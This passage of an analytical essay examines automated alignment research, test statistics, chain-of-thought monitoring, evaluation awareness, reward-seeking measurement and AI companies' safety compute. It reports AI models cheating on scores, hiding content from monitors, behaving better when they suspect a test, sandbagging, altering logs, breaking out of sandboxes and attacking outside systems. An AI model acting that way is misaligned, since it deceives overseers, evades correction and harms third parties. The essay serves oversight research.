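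### Automated research at OpenAI

Anthropic chose problems that were easy to measure, but OpenAI has published figures on its researchers' everyday work, which is much messier. In September 2026 it reported that its research organization was getting 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours, so this is about 25 hours of running time, or roughly one agent working around the clock for each researcher. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. By November the heaviest users had reached $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

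These figures measure how much AI the researchers use, not how much they discover. OpenAI also found that each researcher who ran experiments was running more of them than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. But the company had much more compute by then, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from the agents. High-level planning was still a tiny part of what the agents produced. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

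In November OpenAI published a second set of measurements. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without human help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs a finished model for its users.

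At this rate, agents will soon do most well-defined research tasks without help. But the September report has no separate figures for alignment, so we can't tell from it how much of this effort made any model safer. OpenAI itself wrote that it couldn't assume alignment would keep pace with capabilities. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* that OpenAI published the figures on the same day as Pachocki's warning against scaling at full speed for much longer.

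### What compute can and can't buy

Compute produces alignment progress when a computer can score the result. In August, AI agents costing a few dollars an hour each found fixes for ten different problems, and one set of fixes worked on a leading commercial model. These results are evidence against the view that alignment can't be automated at all. But a model with a better benchmark score may not be better aligned.

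Agents can also cheat to raise their scores. They did so in both experiments, and none of the April researchers had predicted how. In August, monitors flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%). None of these was among the reported results, and only one reached the top three for the failure it targeted. That is reassuring about the results, but Chen and colleagues note that these agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection. More compute will produce more attempts to cheat along with more good ideas, so the amount of checking has to grow too.

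People still have to build the tests. Before the August researchers accepted a benchmark, they read about 25 of its examples and 25 of the models' answers themselves. They also had to find several benchmarks for each failure, because agents that worked on only one found fixes that didn't generalize. If building tests becomes the main bottleneck, as Wen and colleagues expect, a company with plenty of compute will still need more people who can design good ones.

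The length of each experiment also matters. Chen and colleagues expect harder failures to appear only when a model has been working for days. If one test took two days, instead of the 30 minutes a training run took in August, an agent running one test at a time could run only 1/96 as many. A company could run more tests in parallel, but each agent would still wait two days to learn from its last attempt. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could then improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

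Some failures have no benchmark because they are new or very rare. Anthropic's more ambitious hope for these failures, and for research that depends on judgment, is that agents will find a method of weak-to-strong supervision that works in every field. Researchers could use it to train AI to judge work that has no clear right answer, such as planning a research project. Compute could then help with alignment research that nobody can score today.

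This is a sensible reason to start with weak-to-strong supervision, but the method would have to transfer much better than the ones the agents found in April. Their best method lost half its PGR when it moved from chat and math to code, even though code has right answers. Moving to judging research plans would be a much bigger change, and researchers would have trouble telling whether the method had worked.

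## Can anyone check that the results are right?

Anthropic's automated researchers made progress because a computer could score each attempt. Leike's plan depends on judging whether people can trust a finished model to work on its successor, and nobody has a way to score that. Testers can count how often a model lies or cheats in situations they set up. But the worst behavior may be very rare, or appear only in situations nobody has thought of, and a model that recognizes a test may behave better during it.

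### How many tests it would take

Suppose a model fails in a fraction *p* of cases, and researchers run *n* independent tests. The chance that they see no failures at all is:

P(no failures) = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

By convention, researchers rule out any failure rate that would have produced a clean result less than 5% of the time. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the highest rate they can't rule out:

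*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

Researchers can use the statistical "rule of three" to bound a model's failure rate. After 1,000 tests without a failure, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.3%. A model that handles a million tasks a day could still fail about 3,000 times a day. To lower the bound to one in a million, they need about three million tests without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one test fails.

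A failure rate of one in a million would be excellent for a chatbot that gives cooking advice. But an automated researcher that sabotaged one job in a million on average would have a 63% chance of sabotaging at least one of its first million jobs, and a single act of sabotage might be enough to cause serious harm.

Three million short conversations are affordable, but three million research projects would cost far more. If each test took an agent 12 hours, the length of the research job that Buhl and colleagues imagined, 10,000 agents working in parallel would need 150 days. At the $22 an hour that Anthropic's agents cost in April, the tests would cost about $790 million. Someone would also have to judge the results, and a judge who missed half the failures would double the number of tests needed.

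The tests have to be independent too. Researchers could write 300 scenarios and run each one 10,000 times with small changes to get three million transcripts. But if the scenario mostly determines whether the model fails, they have effectively tested only 300 situations, and the bound is closer to 1%.

Companies have records on this scale. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. After these incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Four cases in 481 million is a rate of about one in 120 million, but most of those transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to gain such access. Three of the four cases came from roughly 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached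 the internet, a rate of about one in 47,000. The estimated rate therefore differs by a factor of more than 2,000 depending on which transcripts are counted. Anthropic's first search also missed the fourth case because it overlooked some of the relevant transcripts.

### When the bound stops applying

The rule of three covers only the kinds of situation that researchers sampled. If 1% of a model's later work is unlike anything in the tests, they have no bound on the failure rate in that 1%. In the worst case, the overall rate is:

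0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.01

So even after three million tests without a failure, the bound rises from one in a million to one in a hundred. This higher bound assumes that the model fails every time it meets something new. Nobody would expect that, but any lower figure depends on a belief about how the model generalizes, which the tests can't justify. Alignment research is also unlikely to involve only familiar situations, since each generation of models is supposed to do work that the previous one couldn't.

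A model that recognizes tests weakens the bound in another way. Suppose it always behaves well when it recognizes one, and it recognizes a share *r* of them. Only the other tests tell researchers how it behaves the rest of the time, so the bound on its failure rate there becomes:

3 ÷ (*n* × (1 − *r*))

If *r* is 0.96, three million tests count as only 120,000, and the bound rises to one in 40,000. If the model recognizes every test, no number of tests will help.

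This calculation assumes that the model never mistakes real work for a test. A model that suspected every task was a test would behave well on all of them, at least until it learned to tell tests from real work. So how accurately a model can identify tests matters more than how often it thinks about them.

### Pachocki's argument for monitoring

In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki calls generalization the fundamental challenge of alignment. As models get smarter, they work with more abstract ideas and in settings less like those they were trained in, so people can't be sure how the models will act. OpenAI tries to make testable predictions, but Pachocki describes its large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the company. The results also become harder to interpret as the models improve.

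One of the two main ways to train a model to behave well is to have an AI grade its conduct during reinforcement learning. This can work very well on average but is unreliable in situations the training didn't cover.

Developers can also build on what the model learned from human writing, for example by adding documents that encourage good behavior or by focusing the model on the better-behaved parts of what it has read. Pachocki worries that if they then train the model hard enough on very difficult goals, it could learn motivated reasoning, in which it keeps its good-sounding thoughts but bends them to justify whatever achieves the goal.

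OpenAI uses both approaches, and Pachocki reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. But he warns that alignment may not outpace general intelligence by enough. A good theory of generalization would let researchers predict how a model will behave in a new situation, but Pachocki says there is no satisfactory theory and doubts that anyone can develop one soon, at least without help from more powerful AI. He concludes that being able to check alignment techniques is arguably even more important than the techniques themselves.

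OpenAI wants automated researchers to help with problems like the missing theory, but without that theory it has to judge those researchers mostly by experiment.

### Reading a model's reasoning

OpenAI's main check has been to monitor a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought. If developers reward only the outcome and never this reasoning, training gives the model no direct incentive to keep a bad intention out of it. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, the company hid the reasoning from customers, mainly to avoid pressure to make it presentable.

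Early results were encouraging. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues looked for cheating by OpenAI's o3-mini on coding tasks. They found that reading the model's reasoning could be far more effective than watching only its actions and outputs. GPT-4o, a weaker model, could do the reading, and scalable oversight needs weaker models to be able to check stronger ones. But in July 2025, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, already called the opportunity to monitor reasoning "fragile" in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*.

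By September 2026, OpenAI's evaluations indicated that it could rely less and less on the method. Pachocki gives three reasons, and other researchers have published measurements relevant to each.

One reason is that models now mix reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and software tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, so it is harder to keep the reasoning free of supervision. Google measured what direct supervision can do in a small training run that wasn't part of any product. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon:

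- Signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26%.
- Cheating-related words in its reasoning became 61% less frequent.
- The share of cheating that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant. If the signs in the solutions are a good measure of cheating, then in the run with the pressure, every 100 cases at the start became 126 by the end. Cheating would have been mentioned in the reasoning for about 89 of the first 100 cases and about 80 of the 126. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought cheating had fallen by about 10%, when it had risen by about a quarter.

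Pachocki's next reason is that models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presented models' lack of control over their reasoning as reassuring. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has since found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to. They still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words, and AISI has no figures on how often they do it in ordinary use. Cheng also points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control than any current model, but nobody knew this when the model was released because the benchmark didn't exist yet.

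The last reason is that newer models can solve harder problems without writing anything down. AISI gave models math problems and didn't let them write out any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. These figures appear in a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

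This last change will be hard to avoid. Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers report in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that models reason better without writing when their base model is better at predicting text. Some changes in architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can also increase a model's control over its written reasoning. The researchers call their measures imperfect, but expect models to become harder to monitor as they scale. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) compiles further evidence that models better at predicting text also reason better without writing. Since predicting text better is one of the main ways to make a model more capable, ordinary progress will tend to make this kind of monitoring worse.

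*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at AISI, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". According to 凤凰网科技, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have both reported that their latest models are harder to monitor.

Monitoring still works in some important cases. OpenAI's agents have tried to alter their own activity logs, but their reasoning stayed readable as they did so. METR, an independent evaluator, found no evidence that they had successfully tampered with that reasoning. AISI thinks monitoring is most useful for misconduct that is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning. An elaborate plan to sabotage a successor would probably qualify, but a small bias in how an AI interprets an experiment might not.

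Developers may also be able to repair some of the damage. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's output. The quantity they use is mutual information:

I(output; reasoning) = H(output) − H(output | reasoning)

H measures uncertainty, so the formula measures how much the reasoning helps someone predict the output. They tested the method on three models with damaged reasoning. One had learned to compress its reasoning, one had learned to hide things from a monitor, and the third had become harder to monitor after training on synthetic documents. The method made all three easier to monitor. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models with undamaged reasoning.

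No monitor takes part in the training, so the model doesn't get direct practice at fooling one. But a model's reasoning can predict its answer even when the real motive doesn't appear in it. An AI might write that it is choosing an experiment because the experiment is cheap, and then choose it, when its real reason is that the experiment will miss a fault.

### Models that notice the test

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. In Anthropic's tests, it used credentials or files from outside its permitted workspace in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026). But when UK AISI tested a pre-release version, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of runs. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to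 monitor* (2026) states that "Alignment is not solved" and discusses the wider problem.

The two percentages come from different tests, so they don't show that Mythos 5.2 behaved well because it suspected a test. A model can also consider that it might be in a test without believing that it is. Still, XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI have disagreed about whether newer Claude models behave better because of their training or because they notice tests.

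Counting the times a model writes "this may be a test" can miss suspicions that it doesn't write down. Anthropic therefore has an investigator examine the model's internals during its automated audits. A judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal signs of awareness connect to a concrete choice the model made. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, gives the share of transcripts that reached 6:

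| Model | Share of audits in which awareness shaped a choice |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

Opus 5.5 also broke out of its permitted workspace in only 3.3% of scenarios, almost the same rate as Mythos 5.2, although awareness affected fewer of Opus 5.5's choices. This weakly suggests that awareness doesn't explain the whole improvement.

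cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how awareness changed what Mythos 5.2 did. Even the direction is uncertain, since Google's Gemini models sometimes behaved worse when they noticed a test. At AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They advise testers to treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning calls the situation a simulation.

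Researchers could learn more by suppressing the internal signs of awareness and rerunning the tests. If the 3.1% rose to 4%, the original result would be mostly sound, but if it rose to 30%, the original result would be very weak evidence about real use. Leike reported that awareness explained only a fairly small part of the improvement in earlier Claude models, which is encouraging, but each new model needs its own estimate.

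### Behaving well to please the grader

A model can get a misleadingly good score even on a test it doesn't recognize, because it may have learned in training to do whatever it predicts its grader will reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Apollo Research, 2026) points out that such a model behaves exactly like one with the intended goal whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior. Running more tests with the same grader therefore can't distinguish the two.

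Apollo, an AI safety organization, worked with OpenAI on a way to tell them apart. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, changed what a model believed about its grader and watched whether its behavior followed:

1. They made two copies of a model.
2. They trained one copy on invented papers, news articles and textbooks. These implied that graders reward one way of writing a loop in computer code, while the developers prefer another.
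3. They trained the other copy on documents that reversed the two preferences.
4. They gave both copies the same coding tasks and compared how often each used the first way.

The score is the grader gap:

grader gap = rate of the first style when the grader prefers it − rate when the developers prefer it

Suppose one copy uses the first style 80% of the time when the grader prefers it, and the other copy uses it 20% of the time when the developers prefer it. The gap is 60 percentage points in the grader's favor. A model that followed the developers would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both would have a gap of about zero. Reversing the preferences matters because a single copy might use the first style only because it had just read a lot about that style.

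The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as training went on. When the researchers set the developers' preferences against those of a user or a fictional law, instead of a grader, the average gap stayed small. So the model was becoming more sensitive to graders in particular, not to authority in general.

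The same thing happened with honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could finish the task only by using it. In another, it faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. The early version behaved about the same regardless of what the researchers had led it to believe the grader wanted, but the late version's honesty depended heavily on that belief.

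Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on models whose habits they already knew. Redwood Research, another safety organization, had trained an open OpenAI model to cheat, which raised its grader gap on one task from 33 to 86 points. The team then trained three models, one to flatter the user, one to flatter the grader and one to flatter OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to flatter.

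These results show that reinforcement learning for capability can push a model toward reward-seeking. They don't show that the o3 OpenAI released was a reward-seeker, because the versions in the study had received no safety training. But safety training may not fully reverse the effect. If developers punish a reward-seeking model for lying, it may learn only that this grader penalizes lies. The study's method is a practical way for internal teams to look for the problem during training, when they can still change the model.

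### Looking inside and planting faults

Researchers can also test their checks on models they have deliberately made misaligned. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models and conceal that it was doing so, then had four teams investigate it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) reports that three teams found the hidden objective. The fourth team, which failed, could only prompt the model and had no access to its internals or training data. Anthropic later used methods from this exercise to help audit its real models, and it released a copy of the test model for others to practice on.

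Deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, has been harder to detect. In December 2025 UK AISI published an auditing game that tested ten detection methods, and the investigators couldn't reliably tell the sandbagging models from the normal ones. If an AI doing automated research deliberately did poor work on alignment but good work on everything else, it could be very hard to distinguish from one that found alignment difficult.

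Jordan Taylor, the lead author of AISI's monitoring study, gave a moderately optimistic personal view in May 2026. He thought people could usually catch AIs that deliberately did bad things, either by reading their reasoning or because the AIs admitted it. He also thought investigators could usually find a planted goal if the model was aware of having it, for example by examining the model's internals or by writing the start of an answer and letting the model continue. But he thought researchers might be working under unusually easy conditions, and seven months later his team reported that conditions were getting worse.

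The rule of three also applies to audits. Investigators who caught all 30 planted faults could still be missing up to about 10% of similar faults. They would also have no bound on their miss rate for naturally arising faults that don't resemble the planted ones. For instance, a model might be unable to report a harmful tendency because it has no information about that tendency.

Monitors that read a model's activations, the numbers passing through its network as it works, could help detect thoughts that the model never writes down. Højmark and colleagues cite one at Anthropic that found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of its grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. Pachocki hopes to combine this approach with chain-of-thought monitoring by training monitors that have direct access to the network. Reading activations is probably the most promising way to monitor models that reason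 silently, but nobody has shown that it can replace monitoring their written reasoning. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the limits of many monitoring techniques as "poorly understood".

For now, a company has to combine several imperfect checks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects all their behavior. It draws on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of how the current models were trained, and an assessment of their alignment. Anthropic thinks each of these makes such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

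Going from there to "very unlikely" is reasonable if the four kinds of evidence would fail for different reasons. But if models were good at hiding their goals, the assessment and the experience with earlier models could both be misleading. Anthropic acknowledges some of this danger, listing among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes and that a model's tendencies could change suddenly with scale.

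In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" because recent incidents had made the company less certain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed that "low" was still right for the next model. He thinks Anthropic's risk ratings usually lead to good decisions, but that small changes in them are still "a function of vibes".

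## Will the company supply the compute and heed bad news?

An internal alignment team has to persuade executives to give it chips that could be serving customers or training the next model. If it finds a serious problem, it has to persuade the same executives to act, because it doesn't decide what the company releases. OpenAI's Superalignment team is the best-documented case of a company promising a lot of compute for this work.

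### How the team ended

OpenAI announced the 20% pledge but set aside no separate budget for it. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites sources who said the team got its compute from the regular company budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. The team could also ask for "flex" compute, extra chips for new projects between budget meetings, but executives routinely refused. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and others, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. The team finished its weak-to-strong experiments, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

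Five of the sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Sutskever was on the board and voted for the firing. The staff rebelled, Altman got his job back, and Sutskever left the board and never returned to work, so the team lost the only member with enough influence to win it more compute. If they are right, the pledge depended on one executive's standing in the company. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start, which would mean OpenAI didn't deliver even while Sutskever, one of its founders, was leading the team.

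Sutskever formally left in May 2024, and Leike resigned the same week. He wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs in the company.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and wrote that safety work had to match the stakes of each new model. They wanted rigorous testing and "a very tight feedback loop". Kahn took this to mean much more testing of models in development and less theoretical work on future ones. That is a reasonable way to make the next model safer, and Leike now relies heavily on audits of finished models. But OpenAI had created the team to prepare for models whose work people couldn't judge.

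The team very probably never got close to a fifth, although Kahn's sources were anonymous and OpenAI didn't respond to his request for comment. Leike had complained under his own name, and in September 2024 a former OpenAI researcher, Saunders (2024), told a US Senate committee that the team's leaders and many key researchers "resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed". OpenAI could have answered all of them by publishing the team's share of compute, but its replies that year didn't include it.

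More people left over the following months. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit in April, told Fortune (2024) in August that OpenAI had employed about 30 people on the safety of artificial general intelligence and that only about 16 remained. He described the departures as people "individually giving up" rather than a coordinated protest. John Schulman, a cofounder who led alignment work, moved to Anthropic that August, and Lilian Weng, the head of safety, left in November, according to the newsletter Obsolete.

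OpenAI has also closed other teams with related names. In October 2024, when Miles Brundage left, it disbanded the AGI Readiness team he led, which advised on how well the company and the world were preparing for very capable AI. In early 2026 it disbanded Mission Alignment and moved the staff to other teams. These closures are fairly weak evidence about alignment research, because such research was not either team's main job.

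The case of OpenAI's Preparedness team is more relevant, because that team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team at the end of July 2026, a few weeks after the company's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." By both accounts, senior staff in different groups now handle biological and cyber risks separately. Constantin objects that no single team has an overview of all the risks anymore. OpenAI answers that these staff all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The arrangement could work, but a lot then depends on whether Jain can stop a release.

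### What the pledge was worth

Leike wrote at the time of the pledge that "20% of compute is not a small amount", in a post quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). He was right for a small team in 2023. Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, gives OpenAI's compute as 0.2 gigawatts (GW) in 2023, 0.6 GW in 2024 and about 1.9 GW in 2025. A fifth of the 2023 figure is 40 megawatts. Split among 25 people, that is 1.6 megawatts each, enough to run more than a thousand of the AI chips of the time.

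But OpenAI promised a share of what it had "secured to date", and its compute then grew more than ninefold in two years. The same 0.04 GW was about 7% of its compute in 2024 and 2% in 2025:

0.2 × 0.2 GW ÷ 1.9 GW ≈ 0.021

A fixed amount of compute is a bad fit for Leike's plan, which needs the most compute at the end. Until someone builds an automated researcher, the team can use only as many chips as its few members can keep busy, but afterward it could use almost any number. The fixed amount would therefore have become a tiny share of OpenAI's compute just as the team became able to use a large share.

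The wording also left the total unclear. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it would get 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or perhaps 1% or 2% for three years and the rest in the last. Some people read the pledge as a share of future compute too. The South China Morning Post described it as a fifth of the computing power OpenAI "has secured over the next four years". With Friar's figures, these readings give very different amounts for 2025:

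| Reading of the pledge | Compute for alignment in 2025 | Share of OpenAI's 2025 compute |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the 2023 stock, in use all four years | 0.04 GW | 2% |
| A fifth of the 2023 stock, as 5% a year | 0.01 GW | 0.5% |
| Only 1–2% of the 2023 stock until the last year | 0.002–0.004 GW | 0.1–0.2% |
| A fifth of everything OpenAI has each year | 0.38 GW | 20% |

The largest amount is nearly 200 times the smallest. All the amounts are rough, because Friar measured electric power for the whole of 2023 and the pledge dates from July. If "secured" included chips OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, the pledge was worth more. But newer chips do more work per watt, so the 2023 chips would have done less than 2% of OpenAI's computing in 2025.

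In the summer of 2024, several US senators sent OpenAI a letter, released by Senator Schatz's office, asking whether it would honor its 20% compute commitment and, if not, what share safety research was getting. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that the company would keep its promise over multiple years (BNN Bloomberg, 2024), and that it had always meant the compute for safety efforts across the company, not for one team. Altman wrote in a post quoted by NDTV that the commitment was "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company".

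OpenAI had a point about the team, since the original announcement also expected other teams to contribute. But the 2023 pledge covered only superintelligence alignment, while "safety efforts" also includes making products like ChatGPT safer. OpenAI could therefore meet the 2024 version mostly with work that the 2023 version excluded. Altman's post also left out "secured to date", so read literally, it promised much more compute than the original, but for a much vaguer category.

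### Anthropic's 6%

In September 2026 Anthropic was more specific than OpenAI had been, estimating that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development compute in the week of July 13 to 20 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*). Research and development done mainly by AI used about 12%.

The 6% is a share of research compute, which excludes the chips that serve customers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes an imaginary company that uses 64% of all its compute for capability research and 4% for research that does almost nothing for capabilities. That 4% is about 6% of the company's research compute (4 ÷ 68). If Anthropic divides its compute in a similar way, safety work gets about 4% of the total.

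The definition of safety matters at least as much. The imaginary company also uses 4% of its compute for classifiers that detect customer misuse. If it counted those as safety, it could double its reported safety compute without doing anything new. Anthropic's "safety work" also covers more than superintelligence alignment, which presumably gets less than 6%.

Anthropic warned against treating the figure as a measure of its total effort, because safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model (IT之家, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026). This is a fair point, since the nine agents that worked on weak-to-strong supervision in April cost about $18,000 in total, and a company could run hundreds of such projects without noticeably changing how it divides its compute.

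But Leike's plan has a problem if alignment research can't use more compute. If it can, the safety share ought to rise as AI does more of the work. That shift is happening quickly at Anthropic, where Claude led about 26% of AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to IT之家. As agents replace human labor, compute will also become a better measure of effort than headcount. The first figure covers one week in July and can't show whether the safety share is rising, so the next few will be more informative.

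### The company's incentives

A company has good commercial reasons to pay for some alignment research. Customers won't give an agent access to their code or bank accounts if it lies about finishing its work. An incident like the attack on Hugging Face is embarrassing for any company, especially one about to sell shares to the public. Many of the failures that Anthropic's automated researchers worked on, such as hallucination and obeying hidden instructions, make a product worse.

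This incentive covers the failures that customers notice. It is much weaker for an AI that does excellent work for customers but secretly biases the research on its successor, because no customer would complain. It is also weaker for problems that will appear only in a model three generations away, because a product team has to fix the current model by next month.

Giving compute to alignment can also mean giving up revenue. Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, calls compute "the scarcest resource in AI" and believes that more of it would have brought in customers and money faster. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $2 billion on 0.2 GW in 2023 and more than $20 billion on 1.9 GW in 2025, or roughly $10 billion per gigawatt in both years. At that average rate, the pledged 0.04 GW would bring in $400 million a year, and a fifth of OpenAI's 2025 compute would bring in about $4 billion.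 The true cost of moving chips to alignment could be higher or lower, since many of the company's chips were training models rather than earning revenue. Still, the money at stake can explain why a team of 25 people kept losing budget arguments, without assuming bad faith.

A decision about a release can be even harder. Suppose that delaying a model by three months would cost the company $2 billion, and that releasing it on time has a 1% chance of causing an accident that would cost the company $100 billion. The company's expected loss from the accident is $1 billion, so it does better by releasing on time. But if the accident would also cost everyone else $1 trillion, the total expected loss is $11 billion, and the world would be much better off if the company waited. The gap between the company's loss and the total loss is widest for the worst accidents, because a company can't lose more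 than everything it has.

The example also shows why an alignment team may come under pressure to lower its risk estimates. If the risk is 3% instead of 1%, the company's own expected loss is $3 billion, and it should delay out of self-interest. Nobody can currently measure the risk from a new model precisely enough to distinguish 1% from 3%. So the decision may depend on whose guess the company accepts, and the executives who want the lower estimate also set the team's budget.

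In 2023 Leike could point to OpenAI's board as the body with the final say on a release. That November the board used its strongest power, firing the chief executive, but had to reverse the decision because the staff wouldn't accept it. A board's formal authority may therefore give it little actual control.

Researchers have some leverage when rivals want to hire them, because they can quit. Leike and Schulman both went to Anthropic. But each departure leaves one fewer person inside to object, and leaving can be less effective when former staff are limited in what they may say. Saunders told the Senate that the incentives for speed apply to the whole industry, so researchers don't escape them by moving to a rival. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic has now filed to sell shares to the public too.

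Anthropic has heeded bad news in some cases. It removed the dataset that was making Claude Opus 4.5 better at recognizing tests, and it raised its own rating of catastrophic risk after its models broke into other organizations' systems. But it gave up fairly little in either case, so these examples don't show what a company would do if its alignment team found a problem it couldn't fix and a competitor was about to release a similar model.

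### The charge of safetywashing

Some critics think that companies fund alignment research partly for show. They call this safetywashing, after greenwashing, in which a company exaggerates how much it does for the environment. Researchers also use the word for presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared scores on safety benchmarks with the general capabilities of dozens of models and found that many of the scores rose with capability, so a company could report progress on them just by training a bigger model.

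The Superalignment pledge is the best evidence for the first kind. OpenAI gained publicity and recruits by pledging a specific amount of compute, then apparently didn't supply it. When senators asked about the pledge, the company described it in broader terms. Gioino (2026) reports in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that OpenAI also removed the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured as a for-profit business. A mission statement is weak evidence of what a company does, but it would be odd to count the word in OpenAI's favor and then ignore its removal.

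The Superalignment team did real research and reported an unflattering result: its methods worked badly on the task closest to real alignment training. Anthropic's 6% figure isn't flattering either, and the company had no legal duty to publish it. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic, credits Anthropic with taking bold stands at substantial sacrifice and building a relatively strong safety culture, though he thinks the culture is still inadequate and finds some of the company's other conduct "deeply disappointing".

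So the charge fits OpenAI's pledge better than the people who worked under it. An executive can sincerely want alignment research and still give the chips to a product every quarter. Outsiders would see the same result if the executive were insincere, so they should plan for both cases in the same way.

### Audits, caps and minimum shares

Compute is one of the easier things for outsiders to check. Anthropic calls it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Whether a company ran a certain job on a certain number of chips is a matter of fact, which makes it easier to settle than whether the company takes safety seriously.

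Dean and Larsen propose requiring companies to publish these numbers, perhaps every two weeks. A company would log the owner, code and data of every job on its chips, and convert the hours on different chips into a common unit. People and AI systems would sort the jobs by whether they improve capabilities, and an independent auditor would check the result. The company would also describe about 30 projects from the research it classed as having no effect on capabilities, chosen at random with larger projects more likely to be picked.

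That sample would be quite a good check on relabeling. If a company secretly put a share *f* of this compute into capability research, the chance that at least one such project appears among 30 is:

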